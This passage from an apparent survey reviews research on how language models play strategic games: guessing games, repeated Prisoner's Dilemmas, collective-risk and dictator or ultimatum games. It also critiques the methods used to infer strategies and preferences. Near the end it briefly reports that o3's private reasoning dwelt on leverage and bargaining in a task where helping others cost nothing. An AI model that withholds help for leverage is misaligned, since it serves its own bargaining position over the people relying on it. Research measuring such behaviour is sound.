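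Changing the payoff rules tests whether a model is recalling a known answer. Kader and Lee asked six models for 100 answers to each of several versions of the guessing game. With a multiplier of 4/3 instead of 2/3, the predicted guesses are 50, 66.7 and 88.9 for levels 0, 1 and 2, and 100 for higher levels, which is now the equilibrium. They also used the original money request game, where each player asks for an amount from 11 to 20 and earns a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly 1 less than the opponent. The table shows the estimated average level $\tau$.

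| | 2/3, 11 players | 4/3, 11 players | 2/3, two players | Money request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 4.42 | 0.95 | 7.09 | 1.21 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, thinking | 4.00 | 0.00 | 2.33 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.46 | 0.00 | 1.86 | 1.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 0.00 | 1.17 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 3.14 |

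All six models gave the right answer when told what the other players would choose, so they understood the rules of each version. Kader and Lee suggest that the models did badly in the 4/3 version because their training text mostly covers versions in which the guesses go down. That is plausible, but people's estimate was also low there, so the 4/3 version may be harder. The estimates of zero for people shouldn't be taken literally, because a level-k fit to the same data finds a mixture of levels. A Poisson distribution fits such mixtures poorly because it has only one peak.

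In the two-player version, zero can't lose whatever the opponent does, so a player who understands the game can choose it without predicting the opponent's guess. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) tested four conversational models on this version, with the description reworded to make the game harder to recognise. GPT-4o's average guess was 11.2, which corresponds to level 3.7, while human professionals averaged 27.7, or level 1.5. The average level therefore ranks GPT-4o far above the professionals, even though 36% of them chose zero and none of the models ever did.

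Changing only the game's wording is the most direct test of recall. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, which argues that language models retrieve the solutions of well-known games, proposes checking whether a model behaves the same way when the game is paraphrased. The result is clearest when the same model plays both versions, which Trencsenyi and colleagues did not do. Together, these changes separate the three explanations for a zero in the standard game.

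| Change | Reasoned, with a flexible belief | Recalled the answer | Believes everyone plays the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents described as ordinary people | Guess rises to about 20–25 | Zero | Zero |
| Multiplier of 4/3, expert opponents | 100 | Zero, or no clear pattern | 100 |
| New wording, same rules and opponents | Zero | Guess changes | Zero |
| Opponents' numbers given | Best response | Possibly still zero | Best response |

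No single row is conclusive. A model may recognise the game despite new wording, or misread an unfamiliar description. It may also have memorised how people usually play, in which case it would guess near 20 against humans from recall. Invented games, such as the ring game, make such recall less likely.

Barak and Costa-Gomes show how to test strategic ability separately from beliefs about other players. They classified students as strong strategic reasoners only if they chose zero in at least one two-player game, gave the best response to known numbers, and chose consistently with their own forecast of the other students' guesses. Only 12 of the 72 students passed all three tests. A researcher can put the same questions to a language model in separate sessions, then compare its forecast with real human guesses. *BehaviorBench* (2026) allows this comparison by having models play the guessing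 game against recorded choices from MobLab, an online platform for economic experiments. A model that passes the ability tests but guesses zero against these players has a wrong belief about how people play, and more steps of reasoning would not correct it.

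## Identifying strategies in repeated games

When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can respond to what the other has already done. A strategy is a rule that determines a player's next move from the history of the game. Researchers see only the moves, so they have to infer the rule from them.

Most of them use the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs from the first section (3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player), defecting is always the best response in a single round. Repetition can change this, because a partner can punish a defection later. Suppose the partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good, and each round is followed by another with probability $\delta$. Cooperating throughout earns $3/(1-\delta)$ points on average, and defecting throughout earns $5 + \delta/(1-\delta)$.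 Cooperation is at least as good if

$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P} = \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5 ,$$

where $T$ is the payoff of a lone defector, $R$ that of mutual cooperation and $P$ that of mutual defection. This argument fails if the players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so a player who cares only about points defects there, and the same reasoning then applies to every earlier round.

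### Why a cooperation rate does not reveal the strategy

Five strategies appear in almost every study. The table shows their moves in a six-round game against a partner who defects in rounds 3 and 5 and cooperates in the others (C is cooperation, D is defection).

| Strategy | Rule | Moves | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate whatever happens | C C C C C C | 100% |
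| Always defect | Defect whatever happens | D D D D D D | 0% |
| Tit-for-tat | Start with C, then copy the partner's last move | C C C D C D | 67% |
| Grim trigger | Play C until the partner defects, then D for good | C C C D D D | 50% |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | Start with C, repeat a move that earned 3 or 5, otherwise switch | C C C D D C | 67% |

Tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift cooperate equally often here, although they respond to the partner in different ways. Against a partner who always cooperates, the cooperation rate is even less informative, because all five strategies except always-defect cooperate in every round. One defection by the partner separates some of these four strategies but not all. If the partner defected only in round 3, grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift would both defect from round 4 onwards. Grim trigger would do so as punishment, and win-stay-lose-shift would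 keep defecting because defecting against a cooperator earns 5.

Real players also make errors, so researchers compare how likely the observed moves are under each strategy. Suppose a player departs from its strategy in 5% of rounds. The partner defects, and the player defects in the next round. The probability of this reply is 0.95 under tit-for-tat and 0.05 under always-cooperate, so it favours tit-for-tat by 19 to 1. It doesn't favour tit-for-tat over grim trigger, which predicts the same reply. If the partner then cooperates and the player cooperates in the following round, that move favours tit-for-tat over grim trigger by 19 to 1.

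Cooperation has a probability of 0.95 in each round under all four cooperative strategies until someone defects. Even a hundred rounds of cooperation before any defection therefore leave the ratios between the strategies' probabilities unchanged.

### Strategy frequency estimation

Economists usually estimate strategies with the strategy frequency estimation method, which assigns a share to each strategy on a list. Let $\pi_k$ be the share of strategy $k$ and $\gamma$ the error rate. If player $i$ made $n_i$ choices, of which strategy $k$ predicts $m_{ik}$, the likelihood is

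$$L = \prod_i \sum_k \pi_k\,(1-\gamma)^{m_{ik}}\,\gamma^{\,n_i-m_{ik}} ,$$

and a program looks for the shares and the error rate that make it largest. Take a player who made the tit-for-tat moves in the table. Tit-for-tat predicts all six, grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift five each, always-cooperate four and always-defect two. With equal shares and an error rate of 5%, the probability that this player follows tit-for-tat is 90%.

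*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) applied the method to 234 people and to GPT-5.2. Each person played seven games. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another, well above the 35% that cooperation requires with the payoffs used. In three conditions, the partner was GPT-5.2, with no chat, chat before the game, or chat before every round. In the fourth, people played each other, with chat before every round. Without chat, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds. Chat before the game raised this to 84%, and chat before every round added less than one percentage point to that.

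| Estimated shares (%) | Always defect | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Win-stay-lose-shift | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, AI partner, no chat | 40 | 6 | 9 | 40 | 5 | 16.5 |
| People, AI partner, chat before game | 2 | 14 | 8 | 56 | 12 | 9.0 |
| People, AI partner, chat every round | 6 | 40 | 0 | 12 | 21 | 10.0 |
| People, human partner, chat every round | 5 | 15 | 40 | 28 | 8 | 9.2 |
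| GPT-5.2, no chat | 0 | 0 | 90 | 8 | 0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.2, chat before game | 0 | 5 | 47 | 43 | 0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.2, chat every round | 0 | 23 | 64 | 0 | 12 | 3.4 |

The remaining shares belong to a sixth strategy, which punishes a defection for two rounds.

Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people who can chat every round reciprocate with a human partner but cooperate unconditionally with an AI. The evidence for reciprocity with humans is stronger. The share of tit-for-tat differs by 40 percentage points between the two kinds of partner (p = 0.001). The share of always-cooperate differs by 25.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1 to 52.

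The estimates are imprecise because few rounds help distinguish the strategies. Only rounds that follow a defection do, and these made up 46.5% of rounds without chat but 16.1% when people chatted with the AI every round. The more a treatment increases cooperation, the less evidence there is about the strategy behind it. Anwar and Georgalos therefore say that play is consistent with a strategy, not that the estimates prove what a player would do after a defection.

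Such labels can be unstable even for a single model. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least about 90% of games in every condition, yet its grim-trigger share went from 8% to 43% and then to zero. Anwar and Georgalos attribute this to the different histories the model faced. It may also have kept to rules it had announced. Grim-trigger rules made up 10.4% of statements in the chat before the game but only 0.9% when the players could chat every round, and players mostly acted on the rules they stated.

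Some facts about a repeated game need no estimation. For example, cooperation broke down in 64.3% of games without chat, and the person defected first in 99.6% of those breakdowns.

The method also depends on a list of strategies that the researcher writes in advance. If a player's real rule is missing from the list, the player adds to the share of the closest listed strategy, and a high error rate may be the only sign of this. A program can also search for unlisted rules, as a later section shows for rock-paper-scissors. An error rate of 16.5% also weakens every comparison between strategies, because a single reply can then favour tit-for-tat over always-cooperate by only 5 to 1.

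Researchers can get more informative rounds by scripting the partner. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024), an early application to language models, had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100 rounds against partners who cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were forgiving as long as the partner defected in less than 30% of rounds, while Llama 3 mostly defected unless the partner always cooperated. Such partners provide plenty of defections, but their moves don't depend on the player's, so defecting in every round earns the most. A model that adapts to this will look like an unconditional defector even if it would reciprocate with a responsive partner. A script that defects in a few fixed rounds and otherwise plays tit-for-tat avoids this problem.

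### Exact matching to rules

A simpler method compares each record with each rule, round by round, and keeps the rules that fit without error. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* did this for 10,000 ten-round games in which each of five commercial models played against a copy of itself. It kept the original payoffs in some games and multiplied them all by a constant, from 0.01 to 1,000, in others, which changes the units but not the game. Grok 4.20's cooperation rate nevertheless ranged from 27% to 91% across the scales, while Claude Haiku 4.5's ranged from 37% to 45%.

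The matching compared each record with four rules: always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift. It can return one rule, several or none, which shows when a record is ambiguous. If both copies cooperate for ten rounds, it returns three rules. Most records did not match a rule cleanly. At scales of 0.25 and above, exactly one rule fitted 54% of Qwen3-235B's records but only 3.5% of Claude Haiku's. At the largest scale, Claude Haiku's moves differed from the nearest rule in an average of two rounds out of ten.

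Exact matching is too strict for players who make errors. A tit-for-tat player with a 5% error rate plays ten rounds without an error only 60% of the time, so the method misses about 40% of such players. Like any method with a fixed list of strategies, it can also identify the wrong strategy. Grim trigger was not on this list, and a grim-trigger player whose partner defects once and then cooperates makes exactly the same moves as a win-stay-lose-shift player.

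The records also don't show the models' default strategies, because every prompt described the model as either cooperative or selfish. These descriptions did not always work as intended, since Qwen and Grok cooperated more at every scale when they were described as selfish.

### Classifiers trained on simulated play

To identify strategies despite errors, researchers can train a classifier on players whose strategies they know. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, simulated games between programs that followed the same four rules, either without errors or with random errors in 5% of moves. They recorded each round's outcome (one of four) and the player's action, and trained several classifiers to identify the rule. With 5% errors, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence one step at a time, was the most accurate,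 at about 94%. They then applied the LSTM to language models' games and kept only the labels it gave a probability above 0.9.

The most common label was win-stay-lose-shift for Llama 3.1 405B (46.5%) and GPT-4o (34.1%), and always-cooperate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (31.7%). Mistral Large's games were spread fairly evenly over all four labels. Because the network could assign only one rule to each game, Huynh and colleagues added every other rule that fitted the moves.

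The accuracy figure applies only to simulated players who follow one of the four rules, not to players who follow none of them. The confidence filter doesn't solve this, because it only compares the four rules with each other. Suppose a ten-round record departs from tit-for-tat in three rounds and from every other rule in at least five. With a 5% error rate, the record is at least 361 times as likely under tit-for-tat as under any other rule, yet a tit-for-tat player would make three or more errors only about 1% of the time. A classifier that has learned these odds will be confident in tit-for-tat, although none of the rules describes the player well.

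Many of the same researchers were more cautious in the 2026 payoff-scaling study. Their new LSTM classified 98.5% of simulated players correctly, but they used it only where exact matching did not identify a single rule. They also reported that 94.6% of the tit-for-tat labels and 97.1% of the win-stay-lose-shift labels went to records that no rule matched exactly, so most of these labels indicate only a resemblance to the rule. The 2025 shares came without such a breakdown and deserve at least as much caution.

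### Counting responses without naming a strategy

Researchers can avoid the list of strategies by counting how often a model cooperates after each outcome of the previous round. Let $p_{CD}$ be the cooperation rate after the player cooperated and the partner defected, and define $p_{CC}$, $p_{DC}$ and $p_{DD}$ in the same way. Two contrasts summarise the response:

$$\text{reciprocity} = \frac{(p_{CC}+p_{DC})-(p_{CD}+p_{DD})}{2}, \qquad \text{persistence} = \frac{(p_{CC}+p_{CD})-(p_{DC}+p_{DD})}{2}$$

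Reciprocity measures how much a player's next move depends on the partner's last move, and persistence measures how much it depends on the player's own last move. A perfect tit-for-tat player scores 1 on reciprocity and 0 on persistence. In the payoff-scaling study, persistence was larger than reciprocity for all five models, and Qwen's reciprocity was negative.

Persistence can look like reciprocity in an analysis based only on the partner's last move. For example, a player might choose at random in round 1 and then repeat that move for the rest of the game. If its partner plays tit-for-tat, both will cooperate throughout some games and defect from round 2 onward in the others. The player will seem to reward cooperation and punish defection, although it ignores its partner completely.

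### Unforgiving play and failed coordination in older models

The best-known study of language models in repeated games, *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz et al., 2025), tested models that are now several generations old: GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two earlier OpenAI models. They played 1,224 games of ten rounds each. GPT-4 did best overall, with 85% of the points it could have earned under ideal conditions. It earned 87% in games of the Prisoner's Dilemma type and 80% in a family of games that includes the Battle of the Sexes, where players have to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

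In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 played with a partner who defected in round 1 and cooperated in the next nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again. Changing the labels, units and cover story made little difference, but when the prompt mentioned that the other player could make mistakes, GPT-4 began to cooperate again.

Akata and colleagues call this play unforgiving, which fits grim trigger. Win-stay-lose-shift would produce the same record, and so would a model that had learned it could exploit its partner without being punished. One of their checks fits the last explanation. When the prompt revealed that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, which earned it the most points. Testing GPT-4 against a partner that defected a second time would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

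In the Battle of the Sexes, two players earn 10 and 7 points if they both choose the first option, 7 and 10 if they both choose the second, and nothing if they differ. People often take turns, which gives each player an average of 8.5 points per round. Against a partner who alternated, GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time and so earned about 5 points per round. Still, when asked to predict the partner's moves, it did so correctly from round 5 on, and from round 3 as an outside observer of the same game. Asking GPT-4 for a prediction before each choice improved its coordination, including with human partners. A model that can predict a partner's moves, which is the ability level-k studies try to measure, therefore may not act on its predictions.

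### Evolutionary tournaments

A responsive player should also take account of how long the game is likely to last. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, varied this in seven tournaments, in which language models made almost 32,000 decisions. In most of them, 24 players, two each of ten programmed strategies and two language models, all played each other. After every phase, strategies multiplied according to their scores:

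$$N' = N \left(\frac{F}{\bar F}\right)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of copies of a strategy, $F$ its average score per move and $\bar F$ the mean score across strategies. The program rounded the result to a whole number and repeated the process for five phases in all.

Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated far less when the game was likely to be short, while GPT-4o-mini hardly responded to the game's length. The two models differed most when each round had a 75% chance of being the last. With these payoffs, cooperation can be the better choice only if the probability of another round is at least 0.5, and here it was 0.25. Gemini cooperated in 2.2% of its moves and grew from 2 copies to 16. GPT-4o-mini cooperated in 95.7% of its moves and had no copies left by the third phase. When each round had a 10% chance of being the last, the models cooperated at similar rates (85% and 88%), and GPT-4o-mini gained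 a copy while Gemini did not.

Population changes are a coarse measure of differences in score. Because the formula rounded to whole numbers, a strategy with two copies had to score about 12% above the mean to gain a third. In one tournament with a 25% chance of ending, no population changed at all, which Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret as a balance between strategies. Rounding could also have kept the populations constant despite moderate differences in score.

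The response rates are more informative. The table compares two tournaments in which each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round. In one, language models played mostly against programmed strategies. In the other, the players were three language models, a program that infers its opponent's strategy, and a random player.

| Cooperation rate (%) after | Mutual cooperation | Being exploited | Exploiting the partner | Mutual defection |
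|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, mostly programs | 99 | 16 | 33 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, mostly language models | 100 | 47 | 32 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly programs | 99 | 3 | 20 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly language models | 99 | 9 | 16 | 15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, mostly language models | 99 | 63 | 65 | 40 |

All three models behaved alike after mutual cooperation and differed only after a defection. Payne and Alloui-Cros call these profiles strategic fingerprints, but GPT-4o-mini was three times as likely to forgive exploitation in one tournament as in the other. The models could see up to 20 earlier moves, so they may have treated an isolated defection by a reliable partner differently from one in a string of defections, which the last round alone would not capture. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so the difference could also be due to chance.

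### Differences between developers and generations

In April 2026, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* compared 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models behaved similarly in the competitive and coordination games. The index of competitive behaviour ranged only from 0.28 to 0.38, and coordination rates ranged from 62% to 85%. Cooperation rates varied more, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

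Cooperation rates also moved in opposite directions over time. The rate for OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% (GPT-4o Mini) to 6.3% (GPT-5 Mini), while the rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% (Gemini 2.0) to 56.8% (Gemini 3). All four models faced the same opponents, so the comparisons are fair in that respect.

Comparisons between small and frontier models are less reliable. Sixteen mostly inexpensive models played both each other and programmed strategies, five times per pairing. The nine frontier models played only programmed strategies, once per condition. Anthropic's frontier models cooperated about 30 points more than its small Haiku models, and the paper suggests that cooperation grows with capability. Part of the gap could come from the difference in partners, because any model that reciprocates will cooperate more with partners that cooperate more.

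Behaviour within the games shows how three of the models arrived at their rates.

| Cooperation rate (%) | Overall | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Round 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | below 2.7 |

The final round separates models that stop cooperating once their partner can no longer retaliate from models that continue. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than 54% of games up to round 9 but in none in round 10, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in most games in round 10. The paper interprets Claude's behaviour as cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that the model may not have reasoned backwards from the end. A tit-for-tat player that ignored the number of rounds would behave similarly, because it would cooperate in round 10 with every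 partner who had cooperated in round 9.

The paper also classifies the Claude models as reciprocators close to tit-for-tat, and the Gemini 3 models as grudge-holders close to grim trigger, because the Gemini models cooperated less often after a defection. This measure can't separate the two strategies, since both defect in the round after a defection and differ only once the partner has returned to cooperation. The boundary is also inconsistent, because GPT-4.1 counts as a reciprocator with a cooperation rate of 1.5% after a defection, while Gemini 3 Pro counts as a grudge-holder with 2.8%. To support the distinction, the researcher would need to know how often each model cooperates after its partner has defected and then cooperated again.

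### Cooperation without adaptation

When all the players are copies of one model, a fixed habit can look like a well-judged response to the others. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested for this in 3,950 games of a collective-risk dilemma. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player contributes 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool. If the pool holds less than 120 units at the end, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability $p$.

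If each player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps the other 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each keeps $40(1-p)$ on average. The group therefore does best by contributing nothing when $p$ is below one half and by contributing just enough to reach the target when $p$ is above one half. When $p$ is zero, contributing helps nobody, so neither caution nor concern for the others can explain why a player contributes.

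In self-play, four of the five models paid about 20 units at every positive level of risk. A very cautious player might do the same, but four models also paid when the risk was zero. The table shows units per player, except in the column for the target.

| | Paid at zero risk | Games that reached the target, all risk levels | Paid at zero risk when told that only own payoff matters | Paid after the outcome was settled, partners always pay 0 / always pay 4 |
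|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 0.3 | 0.1 / 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 1.4 | 0.2 / 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 4.8 | 12.1 / 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 36.7 | 11.1 / 16.2 |

The original prompt never stated the player's goal, so some of the models may have treated reaching the target as the goal. Telling the models that only their own payoff mattered nearly eliminated payments at zero risk for Claude and Gemini. But with this goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk (7.7 units) and a full share at high risk (20.1). Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly when asked which plan earned more at a given risk, yet in the original version of the game they paid almost the same at low and high risk.

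The researchers also placed each model with five scripted partners and calculated the best response. The models played it in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all of those it was the equal share they usually paid. Against partners who always paid nothing or always paid 4, the best response was to pay nothing. A model can't know at the start that its partners follow a script, so early payments might be reasonable. Payments after the outcome is settled are harder to justify, and Qwen and Grok made large ones. Arithmetic errors could explain some of these, because the prompt did not show the total in the pool.

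Mixed groups showed a weakness that did not appear in self-play. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target in every game, almost always by paying exactly 2 per round. When Qwen replaced one of the six copies, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually paid 2 per round until the last round, when it paid nothing.

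## Separating what a model values from how well it decides

A model that keeps paying into a collective-risk pool at zero risk may care about its partners, follow a habit or miscalculate. Economists use three simpler games to study concern for others. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other must accept the split. In the ultimatum game, the other player can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. In the public goods game from Teo's study, each player gains by letting the others pay.

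### Envy and guilt

A selfish player would give nothing in the dictator game and accept any positive offer in the ultimatum game. Many people do neither. In 1999, the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that players value their own payoff but also dislike inequality:

$$U = x - e\,\max(y-x,\,0) - g\,\max(x-y,\,0)$$

Here $x$ is the player's own payoff and $y$ the other player's. The envy parameter $e$ is the cost of each point by which the player is behind, and the guilt parameter $g$ is the cost of each point by which the player is ahead. (Papers usually write $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for them.)

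Suppose a responder is offered $s$ points out of 10. Accepting leaves the responder $10-2s$ points behind, and rejecting gives both players zero. The responder therefore accepts if

$$s - e(10-2s) \ge 0, \quad\text{or}\quad s \ge \frac{10e}{1+2e}.$$

With an envy parameter of 0.5, the threshold is 2.5. An offer of 2 is worth 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, so the responder rejects it. An offer of 3 is worth 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, so the responder accepts it.

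In the dictator game, each point given away lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and narrows the gap between the players by 2, which changes utility by $2g-1$. The dictator gives half if $g$ is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) notes that this linear version allows no other gift, so explaining a gift of 30% requires random error or a curved utility function. The equation can't explain gifts above half either, because the giver then loses points and falls behind. Yet the Becker Friedman Institute's *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (2026), a summary of research by Araujo and Uhlig, describes language models that give away considerably more than half.

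Such gifts suggest altruism, which means putting a positive weight on the other player's payoff no matter who is ahead. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) shows that guilt and strong altruism can produce the same choices when a player is ahead. A player who is behind and still gives up some of their own payoff to help is more likely to be an altruist, so a good test includes choices made when the player is ahead and when the player is behind.

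### Estimates for language models

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* reports an envy parameter of 0.454 and a guilt parameter of 0.542 for Gemma-7B. It gives typical human values of 0.6 to 1.0 for envy and 0.2 to 0.3 for guilt, so Gemma-7B reverses the usual human order by having a higher guilt parameter than envy parameter. In tests of experimental formats, Wang and colleagues found a similar tendency in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, which gave more than people did in the dictator game and accepted lower offers in the ultimatum game.

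The envy estimate for Gemma-7B doesn't match its choices. A value of 0.454 implies that the model would reject offers below 2.4 out of 10, but it accepted any positive offer. Accepting 1 out of 10 requires an envy parameter of at most 0.125. Combining different sums may have inflated the estimate, because the sums in the experiment ranged from 2 to 10, and accepting 1 out of 3 is compatible with any value up to 1. The guilt estimate comes from offers in the ultimatum game, where even a selfish proposer may offer more to avoid rejection.

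Comparing a model's offers in the dictator and ultimatum games helps to separate generosity from concern about rejection. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) found that only five of ten models offered more in the ultimatum game, where the other player can reject the offer. A model that already gives half in the dictator game has little reason to offer more in the ultimatum game, so it may consider the risk of rejection even if its offers don't differ.

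Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, fitted the Fehr-Schmidt equation with a softmax choice rule to the dictator-game offers of nine open-weight models. They report the parameters as logarithms and swap the usual Greek letters for guilt and envy. After conversion, guilt is between 1.5 and 3.7 for eight models and 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick, and envy is between 1.1 and 3.3. They cite human averages of 0.42 and 0.49 and conclude that most of the models are more averse to inequality than people. They could not estimate parameters for Gemma 3 because it always offered nothing.

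But their data can't determine guilt ($g$), envy ($e$) and noise separately. The value of an offer rises at the rate $2g-1$ up to an equal split and falls at the rate $1+2e$ beyond it. The softmax rule divides both rates by the noise parameter, which is the inverse of choice precision. The offers therefore provide only two slopes, which can't determine three parameters. The table shows two sets of parameters for Microsoft's Phi 4 that make the same predictions.

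| | Guilt | Envy | Noise | Chance of offering 40%, relative to 50% | Chance of offering 60%, relative to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook and colleagues' estimate | 1.48 | 1.82 | 0.313 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Alternative | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.108 | 0.53 | 0.23 |

In the alternative, envy is lower than the human averages. The finding about guilt is more secure, because offers can peak at an equal split only if the guilt parameter is above 0.5, whatever the level of noise. To determine all three parameters, the researcher could vary the price of giving, for example by doubling the gift in some questions.

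Some of the generosity may also come from confusion about the rules. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by noting that people commonly accept such offers. Acceptance matters in the ultimatum game, but in this version of the dictator game the proposer keeps the whole sum if the offer is rejected. When Cook and colleagues disguised the game as a currency trade, the offers of both Llama 4 models fell to zero. The disguise hid the familiar game, but it also replaced the other player with an institutional buyer, and a model may not value fairness towards such a buyer.

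Inequality aversion, modelled as a fixed cost per point of inequality, may also fit some language models poorly. In *Outraged AI* (2025), people and four language models could pay to punish unfair divisions of 30 points. People punished more often as the division became more unequal. The language models' punishment rate jumped between 15:15 and 16:14 and stayed high for splits up to 20:10, and it depended less on the cost of punishing than people's did. A rule of punishing any unequal split fits this pattern better than a fixed cost per point.

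### Reasoning and generosity

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tests whether reasoning makes models less generous. In a one-round public goods game, four players each kept 100 points or put all of them into a pot, which was doubled and split equally among the group. A contributor therefore got back only 50 of their own 100 points. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it had to write out 15 reasoning steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer cut cooperation by 57.7%.

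They then compared conversational models with reasoning models from the same developers, with 100 trials per game.

| Without → with reasoning | Share given in the dictator game | Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
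| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

The effect on punishment was mixed. The OpenAI and Google reasoning models punished less than their counterparts, but DeepSeek-R1 demanded at least 22% of the sum in the ultimatum game, compared with 10% for V3.

Less cooperation also reduced groups' earnings. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points, and groups of four o1 players earned 740. These figures seem to be the group's total gain compared with every player keeping all their points, which could be at most 4,000. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall.

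The large drops in cooperation don't necessarily reflect large changes in values. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gives up 100 points so that the partner gets 200. A player will therefore give if they value the partner's points at more than half as much as their own, and a small change from just above half to just below is enough to stop them. Beliefs about the partner matter as well. DeepSeek-V3 gave away almost half in the dictator game but rarely cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each point given was worth twice as much to the partner. An inequality-averse player who expects the partner to keep its points would do the same, because cooperating would leave it with 0 points against the partner's 300.

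The reasoning steps may also have supplied a goal. The prompt gave the players no goal, but in one published example GPT-4o's last generated step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". The smaller drops in the dictator game are better evidence of a change in generosity, because that game requires no forecast and almost no arithmetic.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in a 15-round public goods game. Seven copies of a model received 20 tokens each round and could join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, and the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. In 69% of cases, o1-mini contributed 5 tokens or fewer, which none of the four conversational models ever did. However, more reasoning did not always mean lower contributions, since o3-mini's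 rose from 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort to 12.6 at high effort.

Later results are mixed too. In the 38-game benchmark, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, DeepSeek-R1 cooperated more than DeepSeek-V3, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated about equally with thinking on and off. *The Memory Curse* (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. When the prompt contained no record of earlier rounds, the model earned 117 points with reasoning and 188 without it. When the prompt showed at least one earlier round, it earned 200 either way. Even if reasoning had made the model indifferent to its partner, it would still have had a selfish reason to cooperate once each player could respond to the other's last move.

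### One action, several explanations

Some failures to cooperate are mistakes. In a harmony game, cooperating earns the player more whatever the partner does, so even a selfish player should cooperate. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), the reasoning models Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 always cooperated in this game, while the older non-reasoning models did not. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1-mini and o3 both did badly at a task in which they lost nothing by helping others. In its private reasoning, o3 often wrote about leverage and bargaining. GPT-4.1-mini showed deliberate withholding in only 0.3% of its reasoning and failed because it lacked competence.

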